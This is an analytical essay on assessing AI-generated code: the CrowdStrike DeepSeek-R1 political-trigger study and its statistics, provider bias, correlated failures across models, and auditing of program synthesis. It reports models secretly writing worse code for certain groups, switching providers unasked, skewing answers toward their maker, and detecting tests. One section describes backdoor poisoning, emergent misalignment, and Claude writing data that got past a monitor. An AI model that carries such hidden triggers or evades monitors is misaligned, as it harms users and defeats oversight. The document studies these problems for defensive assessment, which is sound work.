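The harmless variants are necessary because tiny changes to a prompt can alter the code a model writes. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, altered single characters in requests to three open models. In response to one request, a model wrote code to unpack an archive that checked that every file would stay inside the destination folder. When "otherwise," became "otherwiseV", the model left out the check, so a malicious archive could write files elsewhere on the computer. With the models' randomness switched off, repeating an unaltered prompt gave the same verdict in all but 2 of 324 cases, so repetition alone would not have revealed how much depended on the wording.

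The tone of a prompt can also affect the code. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026) found that prompts with coercive opening lines led to less correct code and more security warnings than neutral prompts for the same problems. If a model writes worse code for "a clinic in Tibet" than for "a clinic", an assessor has to rule out that adding any two words would have made the code worse.

*A.S.E 2.0* (2026) offers a useful set of outcomes for scoring. It builds each program, runs functional tests and attacks the program with a known exploit, then classifies it as unbuildable, incorrect, correct but exploitable, or secure. "Secure" means only that this exploit failed, and the program may have other flaws. Refusals need a separate category, because a model can also avoid writing vulnerable code by refusing to write any.

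A language model that does the scoring may be biased by the same details. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) found that models, including Claude Sonnet and Gemini, judged the same policy differently depending on which state endorsed it. A model could likewise score code higher or lower because a comment mentions "Tibet", so step 4 removes such clues.

The added detail must also be irrelevant to the task. Code for a hospital may rightly differ from code for a restaurant, because medical records need more protection.

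### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known test of this kind is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. It studied DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the published model directly, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not affect the results.

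The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in 10 security categories, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. They then added a context such as "for a financial institution", a geopolitical phrase such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs", both, or neither. They ran every task five times with each of the 121 resulting variants, producing 30,250 outputs.

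A language model scored each output from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, a person scored 85 randomly chosen outputs in the same way. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1's outputs were vulnerable 19% of the time with nothing added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, a relative increase of 43%. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code for prompts that mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan.

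When asked for PHP code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote secret values directly into the code and handled user data insecurely. The code wasn't valid PHP, yet the model described it as following PayPal's best practices. The same request without the mention of Tibet produced secure code.

In a follow-up, the model built a working web app for a Uyghur group, with a signup form and an administrator's page but no login check, so anyone could open that page and see the users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club also produced flawed apps, but the researchers reported that those flaws were much less severe.

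CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the company suggests that training for this may have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative traits, which then affected its code. It says it lacks the information to confirm this. It also says that the triggers make the code worse on average, but not every time.

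### How strong the Tibet result is

Each variant produced 250 outputs. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 outputs, the standard test for a difference between two proportions gives

z = (0.272 − 0.19) / √(2 × 0.231 × 0.769 / 250) ≈ 2.2,

where 0.231 is the average of the two rates. If the trigger had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large about 3% of the time.

That would be decent evidence if CrowdStrike had planned only this comparison, but it had 120 variants to compare with the baseline. At the usual 5% threshold, about six of them would appear to differ even if none of the triggers had any effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. This raises the required z from 1.96 to about 3.5, well above the z for the Tibet result.

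The sample was also small for an effect of this size. The table assumes that the true rates are 19% and 27.2% and that all outputs are independent.

| Comparisons made | z required | Chance of detecting the gap with 250 outputs per prompt | Outputs per prompt for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 59% | about 410 |
| 120 | 3.53 | 9% | about 1,000 |

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking. He pointed out that CrowdStrike gives a rate for industrial control systems in Tibet but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet. He assumed the missing rates were less bad.

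The comparison also changes two things at once, adding both an industrial control system and Tibet. The right baseline would be an industrial control system with no location. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gives about 23% for standard requests in an earlier CrowdStrike test, released in September 2025, which included industrial control systems. If 23% is the right baseline, mentioning Tibet adds only about four points and z drops to 1.1.

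The 250 outputs are also not really independent, since they are five answers to each of 50 tasks. If the whole gap came from four tasks on which the model always wrote secure code without the trigger and always wrote vulnerable code with it, the effect on those four tasks would be beyond reasonable doubt. But the evidence about programming tasks in general would be only four changes in the same direction, which happens by chance one time in eight. CrowdStrike would have to publish results by task for anyone to tell whether the gap came from a few tasks or many.

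The judge could have produced this gap by rating code more harshly when it mentioned Tibet. Random mistakes can't explain it, because they would make a real gap look smaller. In describing its method, CrowdStrike doesn't mention hiding the context from the judge, and the 85 checked outputs, fewer than one per variant, are too few to show whether the judge was equally accurate for every variant.

The wider pattern is better evidence than the Tibet figure. CrowdStrike's list of modifiers yields exactly 121 variants if the 13 named organizations appeared without a geopolitical phrase and everything else appeared in every combination. Each geopolitical phrase would then appear in 12 variants, or 3,000 outputs. Comparing those with the 3,000 matching outputs that had no such phrase would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about three points. CrowdStrike may well have enough data, then, to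 support the significant effects it reports for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. It also found much the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, but that model could have inherited the bias, so it isn't an independent test. CrowdStrike doesn't publish the pooled rates or say how it corrected for multiple comparisons, so outsiders can't check the results.

The largest published gap concerns the Islamic State. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives a flawed-code rate of 42.1% and a refusal rate of 61% for that group in the September results. If these figures also rest on 250 outputs per prompt, and only the 39% that weren't refusals were scored, z is about 3.5 against a 23% baseline, right at the corrected threshold. This gap is also the least surprising, since most developers want a model to treat a terrorist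 group differently.

### Attempts to repeat the result, and newer models

The most direct attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result failed. In gersonkroiz, *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, two researchers ran 20 tasks five times each with two of CrowdStrike's triggers and with a neutral control. They saw no noticeable difference when a language model scored the code, when it answered yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, or when they used 282 samples from a security benchmark that relies on conventional code analysis. DeepSeek-R1 also solved ordinary programming problems normally with the triggers present.

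This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's claim. With 100 outputs per prompt, the first test had only a 28% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. Its judge also rated 85% of the control outputs as vulnerable, which left little room for a rise. If a trigger raised the odds of a flaw by the same proportion as in CrowdStrike's figures, the rate would go from 85% to about 90%, and detecting that would take about 680 outputs per prompt. The two researchers also warn that they have no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design.

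For *What's in America's Code?*, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model in 2026, using prompts in CrowdStrike's style. Booz Allen used 27 triggers, four of them harmless controls such as a local restaurant. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the customer was a US federal agency. The increase was 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and 20% or less for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, while Kimi K2.5 showed no change. The American model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote code with 18% fewer vulnerabilities for the agency.

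Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but could score only 1,016 because of refusals. That averages fewer than eight scored outputs for each combination of the five models and 27 triggers, though the firm repeated some tests more often than others. The refusals also depended on the trigger, so the scored outputs for different customers may come from different mixtures of tasks. Claude's 18% change was in a welcome direction. Either Claude also changes its code according to the customer, or changes of that size can occur by chance, in which case the increases of 20% or less are weak evidence of an effect.

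Some of Booz Allen's paired prompts differed in ways that were relevant to the task. One set compared a plain software engineer with an engineer at a US defense contractor whose code must meet strict security standards, and a competent programmer would write different code for those two. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, the firm calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment and has no evidence that anyone inserted the flaws deliberately.

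The company Hirundo has used the strictest scoring so far. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service, which stores users' secrets, 190 times for each of several customers. Hirundo counted an app as hackable only if a ready-made attack worked on it. Apps for "a US defense contractor" were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for "a Chinese defense contractor", with absolute rates of 70% and 59% (三村, 2026, *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*).

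This is a good pair because only the nationality changes. But if both rates are out of 190, z is again about 2.2, which is below the threshold of about 2.4 after correcting for the three such gaps Hirundo reports. Hirundo then altered the model to remove its political alignment and found that all three gaps disappeared, which it presents as proof that the alignment caused them. Both measurements are noisy, though, so even a drop in the contractor gap from 11 points to exactly zero would have a z of only about 1.6. Hirundo also sells this kind of alteration, so an independent replication would be valuable.

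The effect also occurs outside Chinese models and outside code. Qureshi describes work by Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, in which Claude estimated how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. It gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Together, these tests make it likely that irrelevant details affect some models' work. None of them measures precisely how much worse the code gets for a particular customer, and a company that wants to know will have to run the test on its own tasks with far more outputs per prompt.

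### Poisoned and accidentally skewed guides

A guide can become skewed through sabotage or by accident, and a paired test can't tell which.

A saboteur typically poisons the training data by adding examples that teach the model to behave differently when a certain trigger is present. Developers screen training data for harmful content, but screening can miss some of it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers don't want. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. They let Claude practice against the monitor, and it succeeded when given enough attempts. The monitor is one of several defenses, and nobody deployed the resulting models.

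Checking each batch of data separately can also miss a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a set of poisoned examples can have little effect alone but still create a backdoor when the training data also contains clean examples. In one experiment, the hidden trait was a harmless one, answering in German. The model trained on only the poisoned examples never did so. The model trained on the same examples plus clean ones answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained a particular first name, and never otherwise.

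Narrow training can accidentally change behavior that seems unrelated, an effect called emergent misalignment. Balcells Obeso and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training a model on one kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, made it misbehave much more broadly. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that training on false facts can also misalign a model. Two automatic screens flagged at most 2.25% of the samples in any of the false-fact datasets, compared with at least 75.8% for openly harmful medical or financial advice. Only one of the two versions of the false facts misaligned the model, and neither screen distinguished that version as the dangerous one.

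If CrowdStrike's explanation for DeepSeek-R1 is right, the trigger there was an accident of this sort. Whether a trigger is accidental or deliberate affects what to test. An accidental trigger is probably related to the training, so a tester who knows that a developer trained for political conformity can start with politics. A deliberate trigger is harder to guess, because a saboteur can pick one that nobody would think of.

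### Why a clean test can't rule out an untested trigger

A test that finds no difference still limits how large an effect the tested triggers are likely to have. If 1,000 outputs with a trigger and 1,000 without it have the same 19% rate of flaws, the tester can be 95% confident that the true difference is at most about 3.4 percentage points, provided that the outputs are independent and future tasks resemble the tested ones.

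Testing for political triggers reveals almost nothing about other triggers. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate, but another model's trigger might be a surname, a date or the name of a software library. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, while CrowdStrike's 30,250 outputs covered only 121 variants. In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, a tester who tried every first name except the trigger would have found nothing unusual.

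Testers who sample prompts at random from real use don't have to guess the trigger, but they can miss a rare trigger just as they can miss a rare fault. If one of 30,250 random requests contains the trigger, the resulting flawed program will be one more among the roughly 5,700 expected at a baseline flaw rate of 19%. Testers might still notice a backdoor that caused a bizarre failure, but not one that only made ordinary flaws more common.

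A standard set of tests can also miss a problem that its developers know about. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent research, describes several training methods that suppressed emergent misalignment on the standard test, but the misalignment returned when prompts resembled the original harmful training. Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect in a model whose training included examples of cheating on tasks. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under the instruction that had accompanied those examples, but stayed at the untrained model's level under an ordinary instruction.

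The model may also detect that it is being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* points out that testing before release assumes a model behaves the same way in use. That assumption fails if the model can distinguish tests from real use. Prompts copied from real requests are harder to recognize as tests than artificial ones, so using them reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

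### Flaws the checker catches whatever their cause

The checker can reject flawed code without knowing what trigger caused the flaw. DeepSeek-R1's invalid PHP for the Tibetan customer would have failed the most basic check, which is running it. A test that opens the administrator's page without logging in would have exposed the flaw in the Uyghur app.

The bias causes only a delay when the checker covers the flaws. Suppose a checker could detect every flaw that CrowdStrike's judge counted, and the system generated programs until one passed. With no trigger, 81% of programs would pass, so the system would need an average of 1/0.81, or 1.23, attempts. For the industrial control system in Tibet, it would need 1/0.728, or 1.37. The customer would wait for about one extra attempt for every seven tasks and would receive code that had passed the same check as everyone else's.

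No such checker exists, and most specifications contain little about security. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a study, funded by the security company Checkmarx, of four recent models on 200 tasks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw each task was meant to test for. In Sternfeld and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-Coder's Python code worked for 88% of the unaltered prompts and was both working and secure for 56%. A checker that tested only whether the code worked would have accepted every program that worked but was insecure, and it would still accept such programs if a guide put more of them into one customer's software than another's.

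An assessor who finds a difference between customers should therefore ask what flaw the worse programs share. If they all lack a login check, adding that check to the specification protects every customer, including those whose names trigger the flaw but haven't been identified. This is usually easier than finding all the triggers. But it works only for flaws that someone has thought of, and a saboteur would prefer a flaw that the specification's writers are unlikely to anticipate.

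The checker requires the pump to be OFF at level 70 or above, so it rejects t = 75 for every town, including those whose names nobody has tested. The guide could still choose t = 45 for Ashford and t = 69 for Benton, and the checker would accept both. Only a comparison between towns would reveal that pattern.

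## Judging a system that writes a new program for every task

Comparing towns only makes sense if each town gets its own program, and many systems don't work that way. An engineer may run a synthesizer once, review the controller it returns, install it and never run the synthesizer again. Everything the pump does then follows from one line, such as "pump ON if the water level is below 65". The critics can still ask why the number is 65, but the engineer could delete the guide and the pump would behave exactly as before.

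Other systems write a new program for every task. A spreadsheet tool writes one for each column, and a coding agent may write and run dozens of small programs during one job, most of which nobody reads. The behavior of such a system is effectively a mapping from tasks to programs, and the guide computes that mapping wherever the specification leaves a choice. The critics' conclusion is therefore right for these systems, even if each program is short and easy to read.

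Suppose a water company has 1,000 tanks, and the system writes a controller for each one from a description of the site, the four examples and the requirement that the pump be OFF at level 70 or above. Any threshold from 41 to 70 satisfies the examples and the requirement. An engineer can read any of the controllers in seconds, and each is proven to meet the requirement. But a pump with a threshold of 45 doesn't start until the water falls to 44, while one with a threshold of 69 starts at 68. Together, the 1,000 thresholds set an unwritten policy on how much water each town keeps in reserve.

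The same synthesizer can be used either way, so an assessor has to ask how the company uses it. A company that regenerates its controllers every night has a system of the second kind, even if someone reviews every new program.

### What reviewing each program can't establish

Even if the company's engineers review all 1,000 controllers and find nothing wrong with any of them, they still don't know whether the system treats similar tanks alike. Two towns with the same tank size and water demand might have thresholds of 45 and 69. Each controller is fine on its own, and the inconsistency appears only when someone compares the two. With 1,000 controllers there are 499,500 pairs, so software has to do most of the comparing.

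The engineers also can't say what the next controller will be. They can read a frozen program to learn how the pump will respond to a level the tank has never reached, but reading 1,000 programs gives them only statistics about the next one. If none of the 1,000 has a threshold below 45, they can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of future controllers will, as long as the guide stays the same and future tanks resemble past ones. That may be enough for the company, but the engineers still can't tell a particular town which threshold it will get.

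Finally, even a minor preference can cause a problem when many programs share it. A threshold of 50 is a good choice for any single tank, and under the safety requirement the guide gives t = 50 a probability of 0.835. If the site descriptions don't change that probability and the system samples from the guide's distribution, about 835 of the 1,000 pumps will have this threshold. Suppose all the tanks stand at level 80 at six in the evening and fall by 10 units an hour. The 835 pumps will start together soon after nine o'clock, and the electricity grid will have to supply them all at once. Thresholds spread evenly from 41 to 70 would have spread the starts over about three hours.

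### Provider bias in generated code

The best-documented case of small preferences adding up is the choice of which companies' services to use in generated code. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, and DeepSeek's V2.5. They collected 30 scenarios in which a program needs an outside service or library, such as speech recognition or cloud hosting, and found at least five options from different providers for each. Their prompts described what the program should do without naming a provider. They gave each prompt to each model 20 times and analyzed 20,026 responses.

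To measure how unevenly the models spread their choices, they used the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Sort the n providers from least to most used, and let xᵢ be the number of programs that use the i-th provider. The index is

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) · xᵢ / (n · Σ xᵢ).

The concentration index is 0 if the models use all providers equally. If they use only one of five providers, it is 0.8, and with more providers the maximum gets closer to 1. The median across models and scenarios was 0.80. Speech recognition was the most concentrated scenario, with an average index of 0.91 across the seven models. More than 78.7% of the speech recognition programs used Google's services, and for DeepSeek-V2.5 the share was 98.6%. The 78.7% share is easier to interpret than the index, because an index of 0.91 requires at least 11 providers and so partly reflects a long list of services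 that the models hardly ever chose.

A reviewer who sees one program that calls Google's speech service has little reason to object. A strict reviewer might have rejected some of these programs because the prompts asked for "open-source services", but the same objection would apply to any other company's paid service. The preference for Google becomes visible only when someone counts how often each company's services appear across many programs.

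Popularity explains only part of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that put Amazon's share of the cloud market at 32% and Microsoft's at 23%. In the programs the models wrote for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was above 30%, but Microsoft's was 2%.

The researchers also gave the models existing code that used a particular service and asked for a specific change, such as fixing a bug, translating the code into Java or adding a test. In 11,582 of 571,057 responses, or 2.0%, the model switched to a different provider without being asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this most often, at 3.9%, and DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama least often, at 1.4%. Google's services were the most common replacement, with 14.9% of the switches, and Microsoft's were replaced most often, with 11.5%. One of the researchers had run into the problem in ordinary work, when Gemini, asked to debug a program built on Dragonfly,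 a free tool for speech, rewrote it to use Google's paid service.

Unlike the preference in new code, this kind of switch is visible in a single program if the reviewer compares it with the original. But people may not look closely enough. In the researchers' user study, 87% of participants didn't notice the change.

Most of the seven models come from companies other than Google, so their shared preference for Google can't be a case of each model favoring its own maker. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested newer models for that kind of favoritism. They compared ten models that have ties to a cloud provider with three controls that have none, which cancels out any preference all the models share for a popular service. Six of the ten chose their own provider's services significantly more often than the controls did. The largest gap was 18.8 percentage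 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

When the models worked as agents and wrote ten files for one project, Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap grew to 39.2 points. Early choices also tended to persist. If its first file used a Google service, Google accounted for 90.3% of the choices in later files that did unrelated jobs. An assessor therefore can't treat such a system's programs as independent samples from one distribution, because each program can influence the next. Catal and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of intent.

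### Programs that fail together

A model that guides synthesis for every task can repeat the same mistake across tasks. Engineers have long tried to guard against repeated mistakes with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, at least two of them fail on about three inputs in a million.

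Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had each of 27 students at two universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests. Of these programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together about ten times as often as independence would predict, and on two tests eight failed at once.

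The students had made some of the same mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson had expected something like this, because people tend to make mistakes on the harder parts of a problem even when they work alone. They caution that they studied one small application and that their result doesn't make N-version programming useless.

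Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, which wrote programs in Python, Rust and Pascal (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
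| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

One very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for most of the overlaps expected by chance among the agents, so their smaller excess, 3.7 times against 10, doesn't mean their failures are more independent. Within a single language, the excess ranged from 17 to 155 times. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

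Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But the one very poor program accounts for more than half of the 387, and a vote easily overrules a program that is wrong alone. Voting can't correct an error that most of the voters share, and some groups of three still failed on 419 tests.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sampling a single guide repeatedly or changing its prompt produces varied programs, using 224 problems and 12 models. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the prompt asked for unconventional solutions.

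Different models also share errors, so using several helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87% for legal questions. In that study, a vote among 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

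Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a second model from another company adds so little. Suppose two models judge claims that are in fact false, and they wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of them. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model wrongly accepts 20%, independent errors would make both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, the figure is 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 only brings it down to 8.2%. Those are the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models of the same family and of different families, using one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. The measured share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. In their data, a more accurate second model would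 reduce shared errors more than one that is merely different.

### Auditing selections over time

An assessor of a system that keeps writing programs has to examine its selections as a whole, and keep doing so:

1. Log every selection. Record the task, the specification, the guide's version, the search settings and the returned program, along with the program's outputs on a fixed set of inputs.
2. Audit the distribution regularly. Check how concentrated the selections are, whether similar tasks got similar programs, and whether groups that should be treated alike were.
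3. Set limits on the distribution, and have ordinary code outside the guide enforce them.
4. When the guide changes, decide afresh whether to use the system.

For the pump, logging the threshold is enough, because it determines every output. If thresholds typically vary by about 8 units from tank to tank, the audit needs about 250 tanks in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 2 units between them.

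A difference in the log may have a good reason, such as larger tanks in one region. To find out, the assessor can run paired prompts, which test whether choices change with irrelevant details. For the statistics, Catal and colleagues set a good example by generating every output five times, comparing the results with control models, and correcting for the number of comparisons.

Instructions in the prompt don't reliably stop a model from switching a program to a different service provider. Zhang and colleagues tested two instructions on a set of prompts that included many known to cause such switches. The models switched in about 30% of responses on average with neither instruction, and in about 44% when the prompt asked for a fair and objective answer. An explicit instruction to keep the original service lowered the rate to about 10%. Code that compares the services before and after the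 edit, and rejects any change, would stop every switch it can recognize.

Limits on a distribution can also conflict with treating like cases alike. If the company allows at most 100 of its pumps to have the same threshold, to spread the load on the grid, it will have to give identical tanks different thresholds. It could instead give similar tanks the same threshold and stagger their starting times by a published rule. Someone has to choose between these policies, because the specification for a single pump doesn't cover the other 999.

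The fourth step matters because a new guide can change many selections at once while every program still passes its tests. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in 2026 by a company that sells benchmarks to software vendors, compares five versions of Claude on the same programming requests. When asked to add a cache, which stores recent results to avoid computing them again, the oldest version never wrote its own. The newest, Fable 5, did so in 16 of 28 cases (57%), though this is a small sample. Across all the requests, the share of custom code rose from 11% to 21.4%. This change may well be an improvement for small projects, but a company's approval of the older model's habits would not cover it.

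Changes between model versions don't always go in one direction. According to *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 3 kept all the tests embedded in the Python code it worked on, Haiku 3.5 removed every one, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) concludes that no single measurement consistently predicts which tasks a new version will do worse on.

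The company can use the log to rerun a sample of old tasks with the new guide and check whether the selected programs behave differently from the originals. If behavior changes on none of 300 randomly chosen tasks, the company can be 95% confident that it would change on at most about 1% of tasks like these. If behavior changes on many, the company should repeat the audit before switching to the new guide. Controllers that are already installed can stay as they are.

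The company also has to know when the guide changes, which isn't always obvious if another firm hosts it. *AI Assurance* (2026) says that providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing the details, and recommends treating a change of model as a full software release. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one of them the next day, and suggests that an unannounced change may be the cause. The trial was so small that random variation could also explain the failure. Running the same few hundred tasks every week would help to distinguish the two. A company can also avoid unannounced changes by running a downloaded model on its own machines.

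### The comparison with human programmers

Defenders of these systems reply that human programmers are opaque too. Nobody can inspect a programmer's brain to find out why she chose 75, and she may have thought of her explanation afterwards. Companies install her code anyway because they can review and test it.

This reply is convincing for a program that people review once and freeze. If a proof or test counts as evidence for a human programmer's controller, it should also count for an identical one from a neural network. The students' shared mistakes in 1986 also show that human authorship does not prevent common faults.

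The guide is easier to investigate than a programmer in one respect. An assessor can give it the same task 1,000 times, changing only the town's name, and it won't remember the earlier attempts or get tired as a programmer would. But a programmer can ask what the customer wants, may know things about the site that the specification omits, and can be held responsible for a bad decision.

The comparison no longer holds when one guide replaces many programmers. Suppose each programmer has a leaning that shifts their thresholds up or down, typically by 8 units. If 1,000 programmers each write one controller and their leanings are independent, the leanings mostly cancel, and the average threshold typically shifts by only about 8/√1000, or 0.25 units. A single guide with a leaning of the same size shifts the thresholds in all 1,000 controllers by 8 units. Real programmers share textbooks and teachers,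 so their leanings won't be fully independent. With a correlation of just 0.1 between them, the typical shift in the average is 8 × √(0.1 + 0.9/1000), or about 2.5 units, which is ten times the shift with independent leanings but less than a third of the guide's.

For the people affected, it matters whether they can get a second opinion. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm uses a language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75^20) would have got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the gap isn't all error. But if all 20 firms used the same model to rank applicants for the same job, they would pick the same quarter, and 75% would get no interview.

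Keeping some human programmers can preserve useful variety, because people and models often fail on different inputs. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared thousands of programs that people wrote before language models existed with programs from 14 models. A pair counted as failing only if both programs failed on the same input. For one problem, among programs that failed on about one input in 100,000, pairing two human programs reduced the failure rate by a factor of 212, pairing two model-written programs by a factor of 119, and pairing one of each by a factor of 407. The benefit varied greatly across the three problems studied, but mixed pairs usually did best.

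A water company that relied on human programmers would probably have one controller written, reviewed and frozen, with a documented rule for setting each tank's threshold, rather than 1,000 separate controllers. A guide that chooses a threshold for every town is more like an official who decides each case at his own discretion. People ask such an official for written criteria, reasons for each decision and a way to appeal, and they don't normally accept "his brain is opaque too" as a defense. The towns can reasonably ask the company for the same safeguards.

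## Making the guide readable or reducing its influence

The company has to replace the network with guidance that people can read, or reduce the network's influence on which program is chosen, to give the towns written criteria. Either change usually slows the search or reduces the number of tasks solved, and some opacity tends to remain.

### Turning the guide into a table of probabilities

A synthesizer's language has a grammar, a list of rules for building programs. Giving each rule a probability turns the grammar into a simple guide, because a program's probability is then the product of the probabilities of the rules used to build it.

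Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *HYSYNTH*, take these probabilities from a language model. For each task, their system HySynth does the following:

1. It gives the language model the grammar and the examples, and collects 100 attempted programs.
2. It counts how often each rule occurs in the attempts and converts the counts to probabilities.
3. It gives each rule a weight, the negative logarithm of its probability rounded up. A program's cost is the sum of the weights of its rules.
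4. It builds programs in order of increasing cost, runs them on the examples, and returns the first one that passes.

Suppose the pump language writes every threshold with two digits. Its grammar is then tiny (a vertical bar separates alternatives):

Program → pump ON if the water level is below Tens Units
Tens → 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 9
Units → 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 9

Suppose also that a language model makes ten attempts, writing 75 five times, 50 three times, and 23 and 68 once each. HySynth adds 1 to every count so that no rule gets a probability of zero. A tens digit of 7 therefore gets (5 + 1)/(10 + 10), or 0.30. With base-2 logarithms, the whole guide fits in a small table:

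| Tens digit | Units digit | Times in the attempts | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.20 | 3 |
| 2 and 6 | 3 and 8 | 1 each | 0.10 each | 4 |
| the other six | the other six | 0 | 0.05 each | 5 |

A threshold of 75 has cost 2 + 2 = 4, thresholds of 70 and 55 each have cost 5, and 50 has cost 6. If the pump must be OFF at level 70 or above, the search tries 75, rejects it, and returns 55 or 70, depending on how the software breaks the tie. The language model never proposed 55 or 70. The table treats the two digits separately, so it can combine, for example, the 7 from 75 with the 0 from 50.

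The table therefore only approximates the model. Barke and colleagues accept this because their search reuses small pieces in many larger programs, which is efficient only if the weight of a piece doesn't depend on what surrounds it.

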